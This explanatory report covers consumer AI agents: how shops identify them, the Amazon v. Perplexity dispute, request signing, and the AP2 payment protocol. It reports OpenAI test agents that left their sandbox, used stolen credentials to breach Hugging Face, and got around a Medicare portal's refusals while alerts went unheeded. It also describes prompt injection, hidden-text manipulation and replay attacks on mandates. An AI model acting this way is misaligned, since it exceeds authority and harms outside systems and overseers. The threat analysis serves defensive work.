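OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, lets a login provider give each website a different identifier for the same user, so two websites cannot match their records by comparing identifiers. An agent's issuer could do the same and keep a private list connecting the identifiers, which an investigator could obtain with a court order. The issuer could still match the identifiers, however, and a website that banned Ruth's agent for fraud could not warn others by publishing its identifier. Short-lived identifiers prevent tracking but also keep an honest agent from building a reputation.

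### Why consumer agents are harder

A company can name its own agents, create their accounts, write the rules and read the logs. No single organisation does all this for a parent whose agent orders school uniforms, and the shop has no agreement with whoever issued the agent's identity.

Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a demonstration in enterprise settings that did not cover external agents from untrusted sources. To a shop, almost every consumer's agent is external and from an unknown source. After reading the responses, the NCCoE decided to study consumer uses as well. Galluzzo said the work would start with basic requirements, such as identifying agents, telling them apart from people and establishing who had delegated authority to them.

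Telling an agent from a person matters especially in shopping. In *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, Kotz reports that two industry coalitions asked for records that clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did. If a parent wants one school jumper and the agent orders six, the shop should be able to tell from its log whether the parent typed the wrong number or the agent made a mistake.

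The usual login methods, such as passkeys, do not solve this problem. A passkey is a private key, kept on a phone or computer or in a password manager, that the user normally unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The device then uses the key to sign a challenge from the website, so there is no password for a fake site to steal. An agent that cannot unlock the passkey has to interrupt its user at every login. If the agent can use the passkey by itself, the signature is still valid but no longer shows that a person was present.

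In August, FIDO, the industry group behind passkeys, was still in the early stages of its work on agent credentials, according to ITmedia's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on NIST's post. Shops and banks therefore cannot yet rely on a common login method for consumer agents.

At FIDO's conference, the biometrics company iProov presented a method that focuses on the person instead. Its Human Approval and Presence Specification, which iProov has released as open-source software, requires evidence that an agent cannot supply, such as a live view of the user's face, before a particular action. The parent could confirm an order for one jumper this way, giving the shop better evidence than a click. Dominic Forrest, iProov's chief technology officer, also said that some people now have more than a hundred agents working for them, which is too many for a face check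 on every action.

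## Amazon against Perplexity: whether an agent must identify itself to a website

The difficulty of telling agents from people led Amazon to sue the AI search company Perplexity in November 2025 over its web browser, Comet. Comet's built-in assistant can shop on Amazon inside the user's logged-in account. Amazon wants such agents to identify themselves and to stay out if Amazon refuses them. Perplexity argues that only its users enter Amazon's store, and that they may choose the software they shop with. An appeals court sided with Perplexity on hacking law in August 2026, but by December a judge had let part of Amazon's revised case go ahead.

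### How Comet shops

When Ruth asks Comet to find a kettle, the assistant sends screenshots of her browser window to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for moving around the site. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, Ruth's browser makes every request to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. The requests come from Ruth's internet connection and carry her session cookie. This is impersonation in the technical sense, because the requests identify only Ruth to Amazon.

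According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, Perplexity told the appeals court that its assistant cannot log in to an Amazon account by itself or make a purchase without a further manual step from the user.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba dated 31 October 2025, gives Amazon's version of the dispute. According to Kaba, it began in November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies agreed on terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's assistant in customers' accounts, with Comet presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity refused to label the traffic, so Amazon blocked the assistant. Within 24 hours, Kaba writes, Perplexity had released a version that got around the block.

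Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or beyond what it was authorized to do, and obtained information from it. The company must also show that the resulting losses reached at least $5,000 within a year.

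### The case for each side

Amazon's best argument is about the security of customer accounts, which hold addresses, payment methods and years of purchases. Researchers had already shown that prompt injection could make Comet's assistant act against its user's interests. If criminals used such an attack to place orders, Amazon would need to tell agents from human shoppers in order to suspend only the agents' traffic. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

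Amazon had also told Perplexity directly to stay off its site. Kaba relies on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which a company kept using Facebook on its users' behalf after Facebook had blocked it and sent it a letter. The appeals court held the company liable, even though the users had given it permission.

Ruth can already search Amazon, compare prices and buy a kettle, and Perplexity argues that she can also choose the software that helps her do it. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical commentary, defends the long-standing view that a browser works for its user, so it may block advertisements or translate a page even when the site's owner would prefer otherwise. On this view, Amazon's complaint that Comet spoils its carefully designed shopping experience is weak, because Ruth chose Comet's version of that experience.

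Educated Guesswork also doubts that prompt injection alone explains the lawsuit, since ordinary browsers have exploitable flaws too. An attacker could hide instructions in a product photo on Amazon's own site. Labeling Comet's traffic wouldn't stop such an attack, though it would help Amazon investigate afterwards.

Perplexity's disguise is harder to defend. New browsers often copy Chrome's label so that websites display properly. But if Amazon's account is right, Perplexity released a new version within a day of being blocked, which display problems don't explain. Amazon's security argument is a stronger case for requiring agents to identify themselves than for shutting out every agent, including those that behave well.

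### The user's consent and the site's consent

Ruth's consent lets the assistant use her account. Amazon's consent, if it is needed at all, lets the assistant use Amazon's servers.

The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, treated Amazon's permission as decisive. On 9 March 2026 she ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding of "strong evidence" that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

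On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order, concluding that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the central passage, which calls the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers had not contacted Amazon's, so Perplexity had probably not accessed anything. The claim under California law was likely to fail for the same reason. The court did not need to decide whose permission Perplexity would have required, so it did not hold that Ruth's consent outweighs Amazon's.

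The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because the company in that case had caused messages to be sent on Facebook directly, without going through a user's computer. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent. Under the rule of lenity, American courts resolve doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

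The ruling is more convincing about the route the traffic took than about who was in control. Perplexity's servers work out how to navigate the store, and Ruth may be doing something else while they do it. The court acknowledged the difficulty by leaving open whether the CFAA would cover a more autonomous agent, or a company with more control over its agent. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, says a software provider becomes legally responsible at some "undefined and currently invisible line".

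### Amazon turns to contract law

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then began to rely more on contract. On 20 September it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and told Muse users that access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had accepted as Amazon customers. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day, accusing it of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

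Amazon also says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta says the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. Both could be true, because Meta says it keeps what users share in secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. OpenClaw's masked requests for credentials work similarly.

An earlier case shows that a company can win on hacking law and still lose on contract. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that hiQ Labs had not broken the CFAA by collecting public data from LinkedIn. According to Ropes & Gray, the trial court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended when hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

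However, Amazon's contract binds Ruth, and Perplexity may not be a party to it. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves. Amazon seems unlikely to sue its own customers over the purchase of a kettle, but it could warn them or close their accounts.

Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The "tool, not a person" reasoning would be little help against a claim about employees' own conduct.

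The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, dismissed some of Amazon's claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling may not protect Comet on those devices if it reaches Amazon through Perplexity's own servers. Amazon still has to prove its claims, and no court has issued a final judgment on whether Comet's assistant must identify itself.

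### What a website can check

A website has three traditional ways to recognise automated visitors, and all of them work poorly for an agent in the user's own browser.

The user-agent string is easy to fake and has long been unreliable. Educated Guesswork points out that Chrome's string also contains "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari". Websites used to look for particular names and disable features for browsers they did not recognise, so each new browser added the names of older ones. A missing agent label therefore does not prove that the visitor is human, or that someone is disguising an agent.

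Published address ranges are harder to fake. They suit crawlers, the programs that collect pages for a search company's index, because crawlers run in the company's own data centres. Comet's requests come from whatever internet connection Ruth is using, so Perplexity could not publish a list of addresses that separates the assistant's clicks from hers.

Robots.txt is a text file in which a site lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. It dates from 1994, and the IETF published it as a standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. A crawler looks in the file for its own name and is supposed to follow the rules for it. Nothing enforces these rules, and RFC 9309 states that they are not a form of access authorization. The file was designed for programs that follow links across the web without anybody asking for a particular page. Browsers have never had to obey it when a person clicks a link, and Perplexity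 can argue that Comet is a browser. A shop could list its checkout page in robots.txt, but the file cannot distinguish an agent that has a customer's permission from one that does not.

### How a signed request works

A digital signature gives a site stronger evidence. HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), which the IETF published in 2024, is a general method for signing chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth, an IETF working group set up in 2025, is adapting this method for crawlers and agents.

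The agent's operator first creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a file at a standard location on its own website. The agent then adds three lines to each request. In simplified form, a request sent at 09:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 might include:

```
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796115600;expires=1796115660;
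    keyid="k7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mP3d...:
```

"Signature-Agent" gives the address of the operator's website. "Signature-Input" lists what the signature covers, here the name of the shop's website ("@authority") and the operator's address. It also contains the signature's creation and expiry times (one minute apart), a fingerprint of the key, and a tag showing that the signature is for Web Bot Auth. The last line is the signature itself.

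The shop fetches the operator's file, or uses a saved copy, and finds the key with the matching fingerprint. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and uses the public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed the signed parts, the check fails. The shop also checks that the signature has not expired. The shop then decides whether to admit the agent, since a valid signature doesn't oblige it to.

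The signature in this example doesn't cover the page requested or the contents of an order, so someone who copied the three lines could attach them to a different request to the same shop until 09:01. RFC 9421 lets the operator sign more of the request, and the shop can require a one-time number and reject any repeat, though both measures take extra work.

Even a signature over the whole order would prove only that somebody with the operator's private key had signed it. It would not show who the user is, whether she asked for a kettle, how much the agent may spend, whether hidden text on a page had misled the agent, or whether the operator is trustworthy. The shop can identify the account from the session cookie, but it needs something else, such as a delegation token, to establish the agent's authority.

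Signing is also easier for agents that run on their maker's servers. ChatGPT Agent uses a browser on OpenAI's servers, so the private key can stay there. Comet runs on Ruth's computer, and anyone who installed it could try to extract a key stored inside. Perplexity could keep the key on its own servers and send a signature with each instruction, but this would add traffic and delay. Companies may still have a legal reason to run agents on the user's computer. Under the Ninth Circuit's ruling, such an agent is safer from hacking claims than one that contacts the shop from its maker's servers.

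Adoption of Web Bot Auth is at an early stage, and its specifications were still drafts at the start of 2026. Cloudflare engineers wrote early versions of the drafts, and the company, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, began checking the signatures in 2025. That year AWS, Amazon's cloud business, introduced a trial version of signing for agents that use its hosted browser. But at the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the thirty products in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests. Muse, launched in September 2026, did not identify itself while browsing, according to Amazon.

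### Whether identification shuts out competitors

A site that can recognise an agent can also exclude it. Perplexity argued that Chesney's order would let any platform block outside agents regardless of what its users wanted, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Amazon has a commercial reason to exclude agents, since it earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025 and an agent can skip the sponsored products. Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to promote its own AI tools, Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity. Browser makers have reason to worry about sites excluding agents, given how websites have used the user-agent string.

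Signatures could make such discrimination more precise. A large shop might admit five well-known operators and turn away everyone else, including a student with a good new agent and a valid key. Web Bot Auth doesn't require a central registry, but a shop that accepts only operators it already knows creates much the same barrier as a registry would.

Anonymity is poor protection, though. By Amazon's own account, Muse did not identify itself, and Amazon still blocked it. Sites that cannot rely on labels have to guess from behaviour, and may block people who browse quickly or use unusual software. Signatures can also help honest small developers, because a shop can then tell their agents apart from impostors that use their names.

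Amazon's size weakens its comparison with restaurants. A restaurant that refuses one delivery app usually has many competitors nearby, while Amazon runs the world's largest online marketplace. Competition law could limit when a shop of that size may refuse a well-behaved agent, and the agent could still have to identify itself. Without such a limit, a company that expects its agent to be refused has good reason not to identify it. Ropes & Gray note that the label Perplexity declined to use would have let Amazon identify and block Perplexity's assistant.

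A site can also restrict an identified agent without excluding it. Amazon could let Comet's assistant search the store and fill a basket, then ask Ruth to confirm the order herself. That would address the risk of unwanted purchases, but it would not replace the advertising revenue Amazon loses when an agent searches the store instead of a person.

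## Agent payment protocols: proving that a person approved a purchase

If a shop asks Ruth to confirm each order, her agent can only buy from it while she is available. Payment companies and AI developers are therefore designing ways to send evidence of her approval with the order. The most fully documented is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. AP2 can show which purchase or limits a user signed, but it is much weaker evidence that the user understood them. Existing card rules still determine who bears a loss.

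### Why card payments expect a person

When Ruth buys shoes online, she sees the total and clicks "buy". Her bank cannot see who clicked, so it judges the payment by signs such as her device, location and usual spending. If the payment looks odd, the bank can use 3-D Secure, which asks her to confirm it, often in a banking app. European law requires such a confirmation for many online payments, and the confirmation must be specific to the amount and the payee.

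An agent may pay at 3 a.m. from a data centre, which looks like fraud. It also cannot answer a confirmation request sent to Ruth's phone, and if it could, the confirmation would no longer show that Ruth was present.

The shop needs to know that Ruth wants these items and that it can keep the money if she later objects. Her bank needs to know that she authorised this amount for this shop. Ruth needs to know that the agent can't exceed her limits, and to have a record to rely on if it does. US banks have no settled framework for judging such agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that April 2026 guidance from federal banking agencies left agentic AI outside the scope of model risk management, which banks use to check their software models.

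### How AP2 records an approval

AP2 launched with more than sixty partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an online textbook chapter. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away. Google has since donated the protocol to FIDO, whose working groups continue to develop it.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and the merchant sells them. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and a payment processor collects the money for the merchant. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what she is about to approve, and it must run on ordinary software without a language model. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats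 every agent as a potential attacker.

The user's approval consists of two signed statements called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and, where relevant, the card network. Either mandate can be closed, covering one finished cart, or open, setting limits for a cart the agent has yet to find.

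If Ruth is present, she approves closed mandates:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a file listing its contents.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and puts a hash of the shop's signed file in each. The hash changes if anything in the file changes.
3. The trusted surface shows Ruth the mandates. She approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
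5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the hash with its own cart and starts the payment.
6. The shop returns a signed Checkout Receipt, and the processor returns a signed Payment Receipt.

The shared hash ties the payment to the cart, so if someone steals Ruth's Payment Mandate and attaches it to a different cart, the hashes won't match. Each receipt includes whether the step succeeded, who issued the receipt and when, and a hash of the closed mandate it was issued for. A successful Checkout Receipt also includes an order number.

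AP2 works inside a broader shopping protocol that handles catalogues and carts, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires the Checkout Mandate to include the shop's own signature, so the mandate's signature also covers the shop's. UCP uses AP2 only when both the shop and the agent's platform support it.

How much a mandate proves about Ruth depends on who holds the signing key. In one arrangement, an issuer that shops already trust gives Ruth a digital credential, and she uses it to sign mandates for any agent. In the other, the agent's developer signs after obtaining her consent on its own screen. The second arrangement is simpler, but the shop must then rely on the developer's claim that Ruth agreed.

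### Running shoes for up to $120

Suppose Ruth will be travelling on 1 December and wants her agent to buy running shoes for up to $120 before 18:00. The agent can't simply write "running shoes" in the mandate, because AP2's constraint on goods works by product ID. So the agent searches first and proposes three models in her size, sold by two shops. At 09:00 Ruth approves two open mandates. In simplified form, the one for payment reads:

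```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 12000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": ["Run Shop", "Shoe Barn"] },
    { "type": "payment.reference", "conditional_transaction_id": "A4wG..." }
  ],
  "cnf": "public key of Ruth's agent",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796148000
}
```

The limit is in cents. The reference links this mandate to the open Checkout Mandate, which lists the three models. The "cnf" field contains the agent's public key, which helps prevent others from using a copied mandate, just as DPoP helps prevent them from using a stolen token.

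At 11:20 the agent finds one of the models for $115, including tax and delivery. The shop signs the cart. The agent's software then writes closed mandates for that cart, adds a hash of the open mandate to each and signs them with its private key. The credential provider checks both signatures, the payee, the expiry time and the amount. Since $115 is under the $120 limit, it issues the token. The shop checks that the model is on Ruth's list, and the sale goes through.

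At 14:00 the agent finds another of the models for $135. It should not try to buy it, because AP2 forbids using the mandates again unless the first attempt failed. If it tries anyway, the credential provider must refuse, because $135 is over Ruth's $120 limit. The shop might not notice the problem, because AP2's standard constraints for the Checkout Mandate cover shops and goods but not prices. This helps Ruth, because the shop doesn't have to learn that she would have paid $120.

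| Attempt | Amount in cents | Result under AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| First pair, $115 in total | 11,500 | The provider issues a token |
| First pair, $115 plus $8 delivery | 12,300 | The provider refuses |
| Pair at $135 | 13,500 | The provider refuses |
| Second pair at $110, after buying the first | 11,000 | The agent must not try, and the provider may refuse |

If the $135 pair had been the only one available, the provider or the shop could have returned an error that brought Ruth back to approve that cart herself.

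AP2's documentation defines the limit as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. A careless provider could read Ruth's 12,000 as dollars and let her agent spend a hundred times what she allowed.

### One approval, two purchases

An agent that bought both the $115 pair and the $110 pair would spend $225, even though each purchase is within Ruth's limit. AP2 relies mainly on the agent's own software to prevent this. The agent must not sign a second, overlapping mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first, and its language model must not be able to tamper with those receipts. AP2 suggests using ordinary code to check each mandate before the agent signs it. Credential providers may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. AP2 also has a total budget limit, but it is meant for mandates that allow repeated purchases.

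*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) examines a related problem in AP2's first version. Agents often repeat a request when no answer arrives. The same mandate may then trigger two payments, which is called a replay. Someone who finds a mandate in a debugging log could also replay it. The paper also describes context-binding failures, in which a verifier accepts a mandate for a different shop or task from the one the user approved.

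One proposal adds a checkpoint between agents and the payment system to perform two extra checks. Each mandate carries a random number, which the checkpoint records at first use so that it can reject any repeat. The mandate also contains a signed hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action. The checkpoint recalculates the hash from the actual request and rejects the request if the two hashes differ.

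In simulations, this checkpoint stopped every attack, while a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none. The random number alone stopped simple replays but let through mandates redirected to another shop, and the hash alone did the reverse. The perfect score is weak evidence for the checkpoint, because Lan and colleagues built the weaker verifier without the checks needed to stop these attacks. The timing result is more useful. Verification took just under 4 milliseconds at 10,000 requests a second, including about 2.5 milliseconds to check the signature, which any verifier has to do.

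Version 0.2 of AP2 fixes part of this by tying each closed mandate to a cart and each open mandate to an agent's key. Even with single-use numbers, Ruth's agent could still buy two pairs by signing a new closed mandate, with a new number, for each. To prevent this, the provider also has to record that her open mandate has been used. If she has cards in two wallets and the mandate allows both, the two providers might not see each other's sales.

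### Manipulation before anyone signs

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 and listed 48 threats. They scored each by averaging a standard severity rating with a rating of how far the agent's features, such as its use of tools, make the attack worse. They then multiplied the result by 0.97 because nobody had yet seen these attacks in real use. For an attack that plants false information before the user signs, the calculation is:

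(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

Eight threats scored 7.0 or more, which counts as high. Replaying a mandate scored 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with several agents working in parallel. The researchers used their own judgement to score the threats and assumed no defences were in place, so the scores rank the threats but don't measure how often attacks would succeed.

A shoe shop could plant false information simply by hiding text on its page that tells agents a rival's shoes are under a safety recall. Ruth's agent then leaves the rival's shoes off her list, she approves what remains, and every signature is valid. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an earlier study of AP2's first version, also points out that AP2 enforces cryptographic correctness but doesn't guarantee that the information used to write the mandates is trustworthy.

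Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-scoring threats. Some risks depend on how companies set the system up. If Ruth's agent and the shop use the same MCP server, an attacker who controls that server can alter both the product data the agent reads and the cart the shop prepares. On a marketplace, Ruth may approve a purchase that names the marketplace when the shoes come from a seller she has never heard of.

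AP2 relies on the limits to cap the damage. At worst, Ruth spends $120 on a pair of shoes she doesn't want. The cap would protect her less if she gave an agent $1,000 a month for household shopping.

### Whether the company still stands behind the agent

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) argue in *Provable Authority* that when an agent buys for a company, a valid signature on its mandate doesn't show that the signer has current authority from the company. Suppose a manager authorises a purchasing agent in the morning and moves to another department at noon. A payment at 12:05 carries a valid signature, but nobody who now has authority over the budget has approved it. Two simultaneous payments of $6,000 can also each pass a check against a remaining budget of $10,000.

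The paper's design checks the company's current authority record just before each payment. It sets the money aside before approving the payment, so the second $6,000 payment would fail, and then issues a credential that works once, for that exact transaction. The paper's criticism is sound, and it applies to human employees too. However, its authors' company, ChainIT, sells the architecture it describes, so this remedy needs independent testing.

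### What the other schemes prove

On 29 September 2025, OpenAI and Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets a customer buy from a shop without leaving a chat program. The payment provider issues a token limited to one shop, a maximum amount and a period of time. The shop can rely on those limits, but it doesn't receive a statement signed by the customer, so it has to trust the chat program to have shown her the right order and recorded her click. This is simpler than AP2 and may be enough when she is looking at the screen.

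Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, lets a shop identify a visiting agent. The agent signs its web requests, much as in Web Bot Auth, and the shop can check that Visa has approved the agent. AP2 leaves identifying the agent to other protocols, so a shop could use it alongside Visa's. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, also registers agents and gives them card tokens that let the bank see that an agent is paying.

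| | AP2 | Agentic Commerce Protocol | Trusted Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Google at first, now FIDO | OpenAI and Stripe | Visa |
| What it mainly proves | Someone signed for this cart or these limits | The payment token covers this shop and amount | Visa has approved this agent |
| What the shop must trust | The screen that showed the mandate | The chat program that took the order | Visa's vetting of agents |
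| Early use | Sample programs with mock payments | Purchases from US Etsy sellers in ChatGPT | Published for shops and developers to adopt |

### When Ruth disputes the payment

AP2 sets out how to check the evidence in a dispute. The investigator verifies both mandates, recalculates the hash of the cart and confirms that each receipt matches its mandate. This works only if the parties kept the files in their original form, since even a reformatted copy produces a different hash. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover dispute resolution itself or the rules for keeping and retrieving the evidence.

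If Ruth says she never approved any purchase, a mandate signed with her own credential is strong evidence against her. If the shoes never arrive, the signed cart shows what the shop promised, and the usual card rules for missing goods apply. If the provider released $135 against a $120 limit, the mandate shows that the provider failed to make a required check, but AP2 doesn't oblige the provider to repay her.

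The hardest case is an agent that stays within its limits but buys something Ruth didn't want. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but it defines unauthorised use as use by a person without actual, implied or apparent authority. Ruth gave her agent authority, and software isn't a person, so the definition doesn't fit this case well. Debit card rules generally don't treat payments as unauthorised if they are made by someone the customer gave the means of access, until the customer tells the bank to stop them.

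Card networks could settle some questions about who bears a loss themselves. They already tend to move fraud losses from the merchant to the card issuer once the issuer has confirmed the cardholder's identity through 3-D Secure. They could treat a mandate the same way, but AP2 gives them only supporting evidence. PayPal says accountability should rest with real-world parties such as the user, the merchant or the card issuer. Its examples leave out the agent's developer, whose mistake could cause the loss. The developer may be liable under contract or product liability law.

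### Whether a signature shows understanding

AP2 describes mandates as "non-repudiable proof of intent", but its dispute rules describe them only as evidence "as to what the user, and each role saw". Even this weaker claim depends on whether the trusted surface displayed the mandates faithfully.

The agent also prepares what Ruth sees. In one of AP2's sample requests, for a $150 rabbit, the agent supplies the text for the confirmation screen and the mandates to be signed as separate objects, so the wallet has to make sure they agree. Similarly, Ruth reads the name of a shoe, but AP2's matching rule uses its ID. If a manipulated agent puts the right name beside the wrong ID, the purchase can pass that check.

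Even an accurate screen can leave out important terms, such as a shop's return policy. The policy may appear in the finished cart, but no cart exists yet when Ruth signs an open mandate, and AP2's standard constraints don't cover returns. A $115 pair of shoes that she can't return would therefore satisfy every limit she approved, even if she assumed she could return them.

A signed mandate is still better evidence than a shared password or a click on the fortieth prompt of the day. Ruth can easily understand a $120 limit and a list of three shoes, but she is less likely to understand a list of forty products with several conditions. Researchers could test this by showing shoppers an open mandate and asking which of several purchases it would allow. If many shoppers got the non-returnable pair wrong, a card network would have good reason to accept the signature as proof of approval but not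 of understanding.

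## The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches: who must be told when an agent exceeds its authority

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in internal tests entered two outside systems without anyone's approval. One belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the other was a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its system within days but did not know whose agents were responsible. The Australian agency learned of the other only when OpenAI wrote to it almost three months later. It is doubtful that any law required OpenAI to write, and the American guidance since published on such incidents is voluntary.

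### Hugging Face: an attack nobody could attribute

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest account of the first case. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet. From 8 July the agents reached it anyway and searched for material that would help with their tasks.

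On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The credentials were valid, so using them meant impersonating the users without their consent. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's databases and internal messaging. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news summary, reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

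Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who relays the company's dates. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and recognised the work of an autonomous agent system, but did not know which model powered it.

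OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They shut down and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand at the time that the agents were exchanging messages.

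On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about OpenAI's own systems led it to investigate further. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the connection on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

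Hugging Face therefore had a clue of its own, but a server's name in a log does not prove who controls the server, since a criminal could have broken into OpenAI first. The two companies could firmly attribute the breach only after they compared evidence. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. OpenAI is still the main source for what its staff knew before July 20.

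### Medicare: a notice in a public inbox

The Medicare agent was researching public spending on medicine for another internal test. It entered the portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the refusals. It viewed aggregate health statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

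Unlike the Hugging Face agents, this one used no stolen login. According to OpenAI's notice, the agent had made the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". It also read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. A better token or a named agent identity would not have stopped it, because the portal required neither.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released on 23 November to reconstruct what followed. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began searching the records of billions of earlier runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, but OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australians. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating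 and investigating the facts".

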